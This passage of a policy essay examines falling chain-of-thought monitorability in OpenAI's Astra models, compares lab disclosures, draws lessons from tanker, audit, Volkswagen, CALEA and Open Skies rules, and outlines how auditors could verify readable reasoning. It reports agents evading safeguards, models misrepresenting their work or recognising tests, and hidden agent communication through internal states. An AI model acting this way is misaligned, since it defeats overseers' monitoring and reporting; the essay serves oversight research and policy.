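The fall in monitorability did not necessarily put OpenAI behind Anthropic. In published results, Anthropic's Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and Astra has roughly caught up. One possible reason for Claude's greater control is that Anthropic accidentally trained on its reasoning, as the company disclosed in a risk report. Anthropic's Mythos models usually have more control than its Opus models, which fits the view that capability affects control. But the gains are not dramatic and the scores depend on how testers word the prompt, so they don't support a precise ranking of the two companies.

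OpenAI is even harder to compare with Google DeepMind on this evidence. DeepMind's depth figures for the small Gemma 3 1B don't show how easy its flagship Gemini models are to monitor, and the UK institute's chart of no-CoT horizons includes neither Claude nor Gemini. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, wrote that a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers didn't worry him much, though he thought a slide toward many loops would be very bad.

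Anthropic and Google can learn a good deal about Astra from OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI can't use those figures to judge whether its rivals have given up more or less than it has. If every lab ran the same controllability and no-CoT tests and reported the results in the same way, each could compare itself with the others without revealing its designs.

OpenAI soon put Astra to wider use, and by September 29 the system card had an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on the model. At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer version. It said the newer version "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI was therefore willing to give up a release, but the reason it gave was the model's behaviour, not the readability of its reasoning.

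OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the September results can't show whether it reversed or continued the decline. A fair check would use the same controllability test on both models at the same reasoning length, and measure their no-CoT horizons on new problems that neither could have been trained on. It would also have to report how much each model writes at ordinary settings, because an increase in length alone might look like a recovery.

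### A limit without a number

OpenAI's one promise was that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It planned to say more about its approach in the following months.

The system card does not specify the limit, and the word "further" means that OpenAI has already accepted the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The promise also covers monitoring in general, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping reasoning readable, though it may be a reasonable safety policy. OpenAI says monitoring could include tools that read a model's internal numbers, or training models to confess. A model that reasoned entirely in latent space could therefore stay within the limit if those tools worked well enough.

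Whether a limit would count Astra as an improvement depends on what it measures. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a limit based on them would count Astra as better. A limit on controllability would count it as worse. GPT-5.6 Sol controlled its reasoning about once for every five failures, while Astra did so about three times for every two failures, an eightfold rise in the ratio of successes to failures. If the next generation repeated that rise, its score would be about 93%, so a limit of 90% would block the model and a limit of 95% would allow it. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a limit commits OpenAI to little until the company names a test and a number.

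Senator Richard Blumenthal was one of several people who asked what standard OpenAI was using. In a September 9 letter (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), he asked why OpenAI had released a less monitorable model only weeks after its agents had evaded its safeguards, and how it had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight. His question about the release was fair, but he went too far in describing Astra as "more prone to deception", since GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra did in OpenAI's coding test.

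Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI the next day, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. He asked the company to explain by September 17 which risk standard had allowed Astra's release. He also said OpenAI should immediately stop offering the models to the public if it couldn't show that they were monitorable enough. That demand comes close to an outcome rule, but an individual senator can't enforce one by letter. OpenAI was still launching new products built on Astra at the end of the month.

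Regulators have more power, but their rules in September mostly covered reporting. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, companies must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The Next Web notes that the report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples could help the Office check OpenAI's results, but they don't supply the missing number.

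Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and didn't do so for its latest models. If the group is right about California's law, a state could also hold OpenAI to some of its public commitments. But it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken a promise as vague as this one.

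OpenAI's own staff would be the first to know if the company went past its limit. In October it fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the 2025 appeal, and Wang had called for a commitment across several labs to avoid neuralese. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about who they talk to, so the public can't count on insiders to report a breach.

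Twenty House Democrats responded with a letter asking OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. According to the letter, OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. Constantin adds that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

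Voluntary restraint achieved something in Astra's case. OpenAI says it kept the looping shallow, and it paid for more monitoring and published results that made its flagship look worse. But these steps were a smaller sacrifice than withholding the model, and OpenAI had not publicly named a monitorability score at which it would withhold it. OpenAI alone weighed better behaviour against weaker monitoring, while competing with Anthropic for customers.

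Pachocki doesn't think labs should go on making that judgement alone. Three days after the release, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, but only as a stopgap until there were shared safety bars. He wants those bars to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

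## What earlier transparency rules show about which ones last

The shared safety standards that Pachocki wants would be new to AI, but governments have often required competitors to disclose information or add features to their products at their own expense. Some of those rules grew stronger over decades. Others remained in force but achieved little, or collapsed when a powerful participant lost interest.

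*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) tries to explain why some disclosure rules last and others don't. Such rules are politically weak from the start, because a few well-organised companies bear the burden while the benefit is spread thinly across millions of unorganised people. Legislators usually pass them during a scandal, when the companies are too weak to stop them. Once the scandal fades, the companies can at least block improvements, and a rule that doesn't keep up with new technology and new loopholes can become irrelevant or even harmful. Fung and colleagues therefore look at whether, over time, people use the information more, and whether it becomes more accurate and covers more of the problem.

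They conclude that a transparency rule lasts only if organised groups use the information on the public's behalf and some of the companies that disclose it benefit from doing so. The figures must also be simple, comparable between companies and accepted by everyone involved.

A 1975 law on mortgage lending eventually met all of these conditions, although it passed the US Senate by only 47 votes to 45. At first banks had to report only how much they lent in each district, and anyone who wanted the figures had to ask at a branch. Community groups used them to show which neighbourhoods the banks were avoiding. Under a 1977 law, regulators began to examine a bank's lending record when it wanted to merge, which gave the groups some leverage. By 1989 Congress had also required banks to report refused applications and the race, sex and income of applicants. Some banks that were good at lending in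 poor districts came to support the 1975 law.

A 1959 law that made labour unions report their finances did much worse. Few outside groups used the reports, inspections were rare and penalties were modest, so the system hardly improved in four decades. Congress passed none of the proposals to make hospitals report serious errors, even though an expert panel estimated in 1999 that such errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and half the public had heard of its report within two weeks. Hospitals and doctors feared lawsuits, and patients had no organisation to keep up the pressure.

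A readable-reasoning mandate's initial prospects would fall somewhere between those of the mortgage law and the hospital plan. Groups such as METR and Redwood Research can interpret the results, though they depend on labs for access. Inconsistent figures are a bigger problem, since published counts of opaque serial depth for one small Google model differ almost threefold. A lab might welcome a public comparison if its models were easier to monitor than its rivals', but no lab yet knows whether its models are.

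Six American case studies can suggest explanations but can't prove them. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the work to eighteen policies and found that they were often ineffective. All of these are disclosure rules, but a mandate for human-readable AI reasoning might also restrict a model's design or require it to pass a test. Rules on oil tankers, company audits, car exhausts, telephone networks and military flights provide a wider range of cases.

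### Oil tankers

After unloading, tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and wash out the others. The oil left on the tank walls, about 0.4% of the cargo, went overboard with the water. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that this came to 400 tons on an average voyage and a million tons or more a year for the world's tankers.

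The international treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, including a cap for each voyage of 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, the cap is less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 that would otherwise go overboard. MARPOL also required large tankers built after 1982 to have separate tanks for ballast water and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater.

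Shipping companies much preferred the discharge limits to the equipment rules. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to a tanker's price and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Most shipping states considered the equipment an unnecessary expense for the same reason. Yet shipowners obeyed the equipment rules far better. By the early 1990s nearly every tanker that needed the equipment had it, while many captains had kept exceeding the discharge limits.

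The main reason is that the equipment rule was easier to enforce. To enforce the limits at sea, a patrol had to catch a ship in the act, and often only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors at the loading port could catch a captain who had exceeded the limit for the whole voyage, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks must have dumped its oil. But loading ports are in oil-exporting countries, which had little to gain from delaying a customer. Any port could check for the equipment and detain a ship without it.

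To evade the equipment rule, an owner also needed help from a shipyard, a certifier and an insurer. Mitchell (1994) attributes the success in reducing discharges to rules that prevented most violations, which made catching offenders afterwards much less important.

It took a powerful country to get the rules requiring separate ballast tanks on oil tankers adopted. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) traces the turning point to when the United States took over leadership from Britain, after more than fifteen years of failed policies. The US had proposed double hulls, which cost even more, and other countries accepted separate ballast tanks largely to avoid them.

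The equipment did not end illegal dumping. Crist (2003), in *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, a study for the OECD, reports that port inspectors found at least one breach of the oil rules on nearly half the ships they checked, though many were minor. Some 10% to 15% of the world's fleet persistently broke environmental rules. By then most illegally dumped oil came from engine sludge, which separate ballast tanks do not prevent. Some of the private societies that certify ships were also cutting corners to win clients.

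An architecture rule for AI could fail in the same way. Labs might obey a limit on opaque serial depth while their models became harder to monitor for reasons the limit doesn't cover, as OpenAI says happened with Astra.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the speed of technical change. According to the National Academies, tanker designs from the late 1880s remained almost unchanged until shortly after the Second World War. An inspector who learns to recognize a ballast tank can use that skill for a whole career, but a new way for models to carry information between tokens could make a definition of depth obsolete within a year. A ballast tank is also hard to hide from anyone who comes aboard, while a model's design exists only in files that the lab controls.

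Shipowners had less to gain by cheating, too. Crist estimates that obeying the environmental rules accounted for 3.5% to 6.5% of a typical ship's operating costs. By the rough estimate given earlier, latent reasoning could save a lab at least three times that share of its spending on serving models. Dumping oil made each voyage somewhat more profitable, but it didn't help the shipowner build a ship that rivals could never match.

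### The audit of company controls

US financial reporting is the most successful disclosure system that Fung and colleagues describe, but it developed slowly. Congress authorised uniform accounting standards in 1934, but the country had no authoritative body to write them until the 1970s. Most improvements came after a crisis. The one made after the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001 is especially relevant because it requires outsiders to check how a company monitors itself.

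Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Larger companies must also pay an independent auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on them. A rule that made labs pay outsiders to test their monitors would work much the same way.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, measured the cost. Auditors don't bill separately for this work, so GAO looked at 98 companies that had outgrown their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The burden is proportionally heavier for small companies. The head of Arcutis, which develops skin treatments, told a congressional hearing that the company had spent $11 million on the requirement so far and that its auditor's fees had roughly doubled, Thomson Reuters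 reported.

Small companies resisted from the start. Accounting Today reports that Christopher Cox, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told a House committee that costs would fall and that small companies needed no further delay. The SEC kept postponing their audits anyway until Congress exempted them permanently, and the exemptions have grown since.

| Year | Companies that gained an exemption |
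|---|---|
| 2010 | Those with publicly held shares worth less than $75 million |
| 2012 | Newly listed "emerging growth" companies, for up to five years |
| 2020 | Those with revenue below $100 million and publicly held shares worth less than $700 million |
| 2026 (proposed) | Those with publicly held shares worth less than $2 billion, and all new listings for five years |

The last row comes from an SEC proposal described in *More Big News* (2026). In a letter opposing it, the law professor George Georgiev supports simpler categories but not the proposed ones. He calculates that about 1,600 companies, 58% of those that now have the audit, would no longer need it (Georgiev 2026). They include GE Vernova, an energy company with 75,000 employees and publicly held shares worth $144 billion. It used to be part of General Electric, so its own reporting record is less than five years old. An AI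 rule that exempted new developers would invite labs to qualify deliberately by moving their most advanced work into a new subsidiary.

Accounting firms are among the audit's main defenders. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, cites a Financial Times report that the firms could lose more than $400 million in fees from around 1,700 companies, or about $235,000 per company, which is close to GAO's median. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, has objected to the exemptions. Its members have the money and expertise to defend the rule for many years, but their financial interest makes it easy for opponents to dismiss their arguments.

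They would have a stronger case if anyone could show clearly what the audit prevents. Between 2014 and 2016, 2.5% of small exempt companies had to correct serious errors in their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of medium-sized companies that had the audit and 1.5% of large ones. Exempt emerging growth companies had the highest rate, at 4%, but they are also younger. GAO reviewed a study of audited companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. The auditor had warned about the controls beforehand in 34% of cases and approved them in the other 66%.

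The audit's cost is visible every year, but its benefit is mostly the fraud it prevents, which is hard to see. Monitoring an AI model has the same political weakness. After a few years without incidents, a mandate would look like a waste of money, even if it had prevented them.

Investors give companies some reason to accept scrutiny even without a rule. Several studies in GAO's review suggest that companies that disclose less pay more to raise money, because investors want compensation for the added uncertainty. AI customers never see the reasoning, so they can't put similar pressure on AI companies.

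Exemptions for small companies would also be more dangerous in AI than in financial reporting. When a small drug company publishes bad accounts, its own investors lose most of the money, but if a small lab releases a much cheaper model that reasons in latent space, large labs may feel they have to copy it.

### Emissions tests and Volkswagen

Regulators in the US and Europe used to test a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where they ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised the test from clues such as a steering wheel that didn't turn. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during the test, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

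Volkswagen sold about 11 million of these diesel cars worldwide, including nearly half a million in the US. Better equipment would probably have cost a few hundred dollars per car, and settings that complied with emissions rules also made the cars less convenient or less economical to run.

Volkswagen began selling the cars in the US in 2008, and researchers at West Virginia University published the first clear evidence in 2014. With a small grant from a non-profit group, they had put portable instruments in a few diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen then blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015 only because regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the next year for sale in the US until it explained the results.

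The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation. If the company saved $300 on each car, it saved $3.3 billion in total, about a tenth of that cost. Cheating would then have looked profitable to a manager who put the chance of discovery below about 10%. Volkswagen's managers had some reason to think they wouldn't be caught, since the official test was predictable and other manufacturers had been using similar tricks for years. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that behaved differently during tests, at a total cost of around $1 billion.

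Enforcement was even weaker in Europe. A carmaker could choose which EU country approved its cars, and it paid the testing laboratory itself. After the scandal, the EU introduced tests on real roads, which carmakers had resisted. At first, new diesels could still pass while emitting 2.1 times the legal limit on the road. But the limits survived, and the checks became much harder to cheat.

The Volkswagen case warns drafters about outcome rules with fixed tests. AI increases the risk because a model can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to, as Astra's frequent remarks about being tested suggest. Prosecutors could trace Volkswagen's software to the engineers who wrote it and managers who knew about it, but a lab whose model behaved differently under test might truthfully say that nobody had intended it to.

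Outsiders could also test Volkswagen's cars without the company's help, by renting a Passat, attaching an instrument to its exhaust pipe and comparing the reading with a legal limit. With AI, they can't measure how readable a model's raw reasoning is unless the lab provides it. The Volkswagen researchers' results stayed useful for years because the same engines were still on sale and on the road. OpenAI released Astra's successor within three months, so an investigation as slow as the Volkswagen one would report on a model that hardly anyone still used.

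### Wiretap access in telephone networks

In the early 1990s, American telephone companies were switching to digital and mobile networks, which made it harder for police to listen to a suspect's calls. The FBI persuaded Congress to pass the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994. CALEA requires carriers to build networks that can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police when a court orders it.

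CALEA is an outcome rule. It prohibits law enforcement agencies from dictating network design and lets the industry write technical standards. A carrier that follows an accepted standard is presumed to comply. Every court-ordered wiretap tests whether the carrier can deliver the calls. If it can't, the investigators know at once, and a court can fine the carrier up to $10,000 a day.

Carriers objected to the expense, and civil liberties groups objected to networks designed for surveillance. Congress dealt with the carriers' objection partly by authorising $500 million to upgrade equipment they had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves.

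The money helped the law pass, but implementation was slow. The FBI and the industry argued for years over which features the standards should include, and the main deadline slipped from October 1998 to June 2000, with further extensions for some carriers. In the mid-2000s, many older landline switches still didn't have the wiretap software turned on, although most newer mobile switches did.

CALEA then expanded, which is unusual for a rule that burdens a powerful industry. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied it to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one, and the companies had to comply by May 2007. But the FBI has not managed to get the law extended to encrypted messaging apps, so the law covers a shrinking share of private conversation. Similarly,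 a readable-reasoning mandate that applied only to the text models write could remain in force while models did more and more of their reasoning outside that text.

Access built for the government can also attract intruders. In 2024 American officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telecom carriers and copied some information related to court-ordered wiretaps. A regulator that collected raw reasoning from labs' models would also have to guard it against theft, because rivals could train their own models on it.

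CALEA lasted largely because the FBI needs wiretap access for its own investigations and has the political influence and daily experience to defend it. No government agency yet depends on AI models' reasoning in that way. An agency that used the reasoning to investigate every serious AI incident might come closest, but it would use it far less often than the police use wiretaps.

The carriers also had little reason to fear competition. Their American rivals faced the same requirement, a foreign company couldn't easily replace a local telephone network, and the wiretap equipment didn't make calls worse. A ban on latent reasoning, by contrast, could make a lab's product slower and more expensive than one from a country without the ban.

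Sharing the cost would also be harder, because Congress could pay carriers once to upgrade a known set of switches, while a lab's loss recurs with every request it serves. Public money would go further if spent on better monitors and more efficient ways to reason in text. These would reduce every lab's gain from breaking the rule, and the government wouldn't have to work out how much each lab had given up.

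### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military forces. Countries signed it in 1992, just after the Cold War, and it took effect in 2002. It eventually had 34 members, which made more than 1,500 flights. The host country gets notice of each flight and sends its own staff on board. The cameras can't show details smaller than about 30 centimetres, and any member can get copies of the pictures.

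Violations were easy to see, since a country either allowed the flight or didn't. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and refused flights near parts of its border with Georgia. The United States complained for years and responded by limiting Russian flights over US territory. In 2019 Russia also refused a flight over a large military exercise.

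American critics said Russia was breaking the rules while using its own flights to study US infrastructure. They also objected to spending about $250 million to replace two ageing aircraft when the US already had better pictures from satellites. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021. The treaty still exists, but without the two countries it was mainly about.

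European governments valued the flights more because few of them had good satellites. They asked the US to stay but couldn't force it to. The treaty had no penalty for refusing a flight, and any member could leave with six months' notice. The other members could respond only by refusing flights themselves or by leaving, and either response made the treaty less useful.

A readability agreement would be harder to keep than the Open Skies treaty in one respect. Open Skies let countries observe each other's forces but didn't limit those forces, so a country that left gained some secrecy and saved the cost of the flights. A country that left a readability agreement could also start using cheaper and perhaps more capable models. Armies also change slowly enough that a photograph is still useful months later, but an inspection of a lab's latest training run may not be.

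The United States had less to lose by leaving the Open Skies Treaty than it would by leaving an agreement that requires readable AI reasoning, because it had satellites to replace the treaty's observation flights. If models stopped reasoning in readable text, overseers might have no equally good substitute, so even a leading AI country has some reason to stay in such an agreement.

### What kept the stronger rules alive

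The table sets the cases side by side, with the tanker rules in separate rows because they had such different results.

| Rule | How a breach comes to light | Who gains from enforcement | What an offender can lose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker equipment | Inspection in any port | Coastal states | Use of the port | Shipowner |
| Tanker discharge limits | Patrols at sea, or clean tanks at loading | Coastal states, but not loading ports | A fine, often a low one | Shipowner |
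| Audit of company controls | Yearly audit | Audit firms and investors | Investors' trust | Company |
| Laboratory emissions tests | Independent tests on the road | The public, with no paid defender | Approval to sell cars | Carmaker |
| CALEA | A failed wiretap | The FBI | Up to $10,000 a day | Shared for old equipment |
| Open Skies | A refused flight | Countries with few satellites | Flights over the other side | Each member |

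Visible violations greatly helped shipping inspectors, because a port could turn away a tanker that broke the rules. They couldn't save the Open Skies treaty, because nobody could shut Russia or the United States out of anything they badly needed. A drafter who makes violations visible therefore still needs an enforcer with that kind of power. California and federal regulators had it over Volkswagen, since they controlled access to a market the company needed, but for years they lacked a test that could expose the cheating.

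Cost sharing seems to matter less. Shipowners installed the equipment without a subsidy, while carriers under CALEA received up to half a billion dollars and still missed their deadlines. But cost sharing may have enabled CALEA to pass.

A defender with its own stake in the rule matters more over time. The FBI was strong enough to extend CALEA, and audit firms still defend their part of Sarbanes-Oxley after more than two decades, even as the rule shrinks. In AI, the nearest equivalents would be outside evaluators, insurers and companies that sell monitoring tools. A mandate could create such an industry by requiring labs to hire these firms. But it should not let labs freely choose and pay their own inspectors, because competition for clients corrupted some ship certifiers and weakened European car testing.

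Lawmakers also had time to correct the mistakes in all of these rules. Congress repaired financial disclosure after successive scandals. The EU could introduce road tests after Volkswagen's fraud because no carmaker had gained a decisive lead over the industry in a few months by cheating, and the same companies were still competing on roughly equal terms.

AI developers may not have that much time. In an earlier example of the repeated game, the race had a one-in-four chance of being settled in each six-month period. Volkswagen sold its cars for about seven years, or fourteen periods, before it confessed. At those odds, the chance that the race would still be open when the truth came out is only about 2%. A readable-reasoning mandate would therefore need frequent inspection and real power over market access from its first day, because a scandal might come too late to add them.

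## Verifying that a lab complies

An inspector who can keep a model off the market still has to work out whether its reasoning is readable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions: the model writes out its reasoning, it needs that reasoning for hard problems, people can read the text, the text reflects the model's computation, and a monitor can catch harm by reading it, better than by watching actions alone. An auditor would check the conditions in that order, because if one fails, good results on the later ones are meaningless.

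To decide what labs should report, Davies and Bearman listed 21 candidates from research papers and the labs' own disclosures. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether there is a proven way to measure it, whether an outsider could verify it, how easily a lab could produce it and how willing a lab would be to release it. They used the best candidates for each link to audit what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026, and gave all three labs the same marks.

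| Link | What the lab would provide | Score out of 25 | Disclosure by all three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning | Raw reasoning and design details, for approved outsiders | 22 and 17 | Partial |
| People can read it | A legibility score | 18 | Partial |
| It reflects the computation | Results of three kinds of faithfulness test | 19 to 20 | Partial |
| A monitor catches harm | Share of harmful acts that escape the monitor | 19 | Partial |
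| It adds to watching actions | Monitor's results with and without the reasoning | 16 | Full |

The scores are rough. Davies and Bearman define only the values 1 and 5, and two people did the scoring, although about ten other researchers commented on the leading candidates. A "partial" mark can mean that a lab tested only one kind of task or published summaries instead of the raw data. Even the "full" marks are generous, since the labs used different tasks and measures.

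One rejected indicator, training pressure on the CoT, matters a great deal for the sample training rule, which bans grading the CoT. It got the top score for informativeness but the lowest for outside verification, and only 12 overall. The five chosen indicators could show that a model's reasoning had deteriorated, but an auditor would need the lab's training records to find out whether the lab had broken the rule.

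### Does the model need its reasoning?

A model can write plenty of text while doing much of its thinking outside that text. In a July 2026 version of the paper, the first indicator was access to the raw reasoning. In the version published after GPT-6 Astra's release, it also includes access to details of the model's design, which labs guard much more closely.

Redwood Research proposed a way to check the design without revealing it. A lab would report the opaque serial depth of its near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and an outside evaluator would verify the figures by interviewing employees. Employees could also go to the evaluator themselves to report a false figure. The lab would publish its counting method and apply it to models with public weights, so anyone could check the method. A lab that used a mathematical shortcut to lower its own count would have to use the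 same shortcut on the public models.

The evaluator would depend heavily on employees' willingness to talk. Suppose the lab reports a false figure, and each employee who knows this has a 20% chance of revealing it in an interview. If they decide independently, interviewing eight of them has an 83% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.8⁸). If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of exposure falls to 34%. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October could have that effect, whatever the reason for it.

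Measuring depth also misses some kinds of hidden communication. Agents can pass each other parts of their stored internal numbers, which may add very little depth but leaves a monitor with no messages to read. Redwood Research therefore wants labs to say whether their agents communicate or keep shared memories in this form. If agents communicated this way during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, investigators would lose much of the evidence of how they worked together.

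An auditor can also test the model by stopping it from writing out its reasoning and measuring how much worse it does on hard problems. In Redwood Research's version of this test, the lab would first train the model on similar problems, so that a low score wouldn't just reflect a lack of practice.

### Can people read it, and does it reflect the computation?

Davies and Bearman propose grading legibility on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would grade the reasoning after researchers had checked its scores against people's. It would grade only reasoning from tasks that the model being tested had solved, and the lab would report scores for each type of task separately. To score well, the reasoning has to make sense to someone with the user's language skills and no outside help.

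Google DeepMind already reports legibility in this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI use other definitions. In an October report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have found the extracts hard to follow. An automated grader might have understood them, since it may be able to read a compressed style that people can't. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with human readers whenever a new model writes differently.

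Readable text can still misrepresent the computation in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. The auditor adds a hint to a question and, where the hint changes the answer, checks whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need to write something in order to compute, even though its words don't describe the computation. The auditor alters or removes parts of the text and checks whether the model's performance falls as expected.
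- The exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. The auditor rewords the text without changing its meaning, and a fall in accuracy suggests that the original words were doing hidden work.

Davies and Bearman want labs to run all three before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether that training did damage. None of the three labs reports the full set.

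They also recommend tracking CoT controllability alongside the five indicators. Google DeepMind found that its Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro at similar lengths, but called Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models". Anthropic has also raised concerns about its Mythos models. Including OpenAI's results for Astra, all three companies have now reported that their newest models are in some way harder to monitor.

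### Does a monitor catch harm?

METR already runs tests in which a monitor has to spot an agent's second task, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). These tests are like the ones Hubinger proposed for an outcome rule. Davies and Bearman would have each lab report how many harmful acts the monitor misses in such tests, and how that monitor differs from the one the lab uses every day. They would include cases in which the agent's reasoning argues that a harmful act is permitted, because a monitor may believe the argument.

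Redwood Research wants labs to go beyond stress tests based on sabotage tasks. Some tests would use real misbehaviour from everyday use and check how much of the planning appeared in the model's written reasoning. The most demanding would plant a known fault in a model and see whether auditors could explain what it does, why and in what situations, which a detection rate can't measure. Outside experts would see the unredacted results.

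For the last link, the lab runs its monitor three times on the same cases, with the actions alone, the reasoning alone and both together. If adding the reasoning no longer helps the monitor, the reasoning may have become too poor to be useful, or the monitor may have become better at judging actions. An auditor could use the results from the earlier links to tell which had happened. The case for a mandate would be weaker if the monitor had improved enough to work as well from the actions alone.

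None of the five indicators would show that a lab had left its monitors switched off, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case. Davies and Bearman leave monitor coverage out of their study, though they note that testers have found gaps in it. An auditor should add a sixth check by comparing the lab's records of everything its agents ran with the monitor's records of what it read.

### What labs have let outsiders see

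Labs have shown raw reasoning to outsiders several times. METR saw GPT-5's full reasoning in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed METR's report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

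That exercise went further than earlier ones because the companies had no right to approve the final report. But any of them could have dropped out without the public finding out. METR also admits sometimes holding back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less need to be tactful.

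In the autumn, labs began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face behaviour, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can examine models during training and question the people who build them.

Anthropic went furthest, giving six METR employees access similar to what its own risk teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

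In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire is narrower. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models and their raw reasoning, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models Redwood Research most wants outsiders to follow.

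Apollo Research will check four claims about OpenAI's models, including that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

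Redwood Research's plan to verify depth through interviews would work badly under those terms. If an engineer contradicted OpenAI's figure, the public might learn only that the company had declined to confirm something. A mandate that relies on interviews should therefore let auditors report what staff say, without naming them, at least to the regulator.

Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific safety question. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell evaluators about a model's architecture if the information were "highly relevant" to a risk assessment. Each company decides for itself what is proportionate or relevant, and a mandate would have to remove that discretion.

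### Why labs hold back

Anthropic warns that information about architectures carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Of the labs' reasons for refusing access, this is the hardest to answer, because a visitor could give away a valuable idea in one sentence. METR has tried to reassure companies by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and limiting who sees the most sensitive. But in 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a lab could reasonably worry about the next attempt. Redwood Research's method helps reduce the risk of leaks because the evaluator never has to learn the architecture.

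Labs also fear that rivals will train models on their raw reasoning. Such training takes a lot of text, so a lab can reduce the risk by having auditors read the reasoning on company machines, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do. Davies and Bearman ask for access through a software connection, which would let auditors run many more tests but also make it easier to copy text in bulk. A regulator could limit such connections to the lab's premises.

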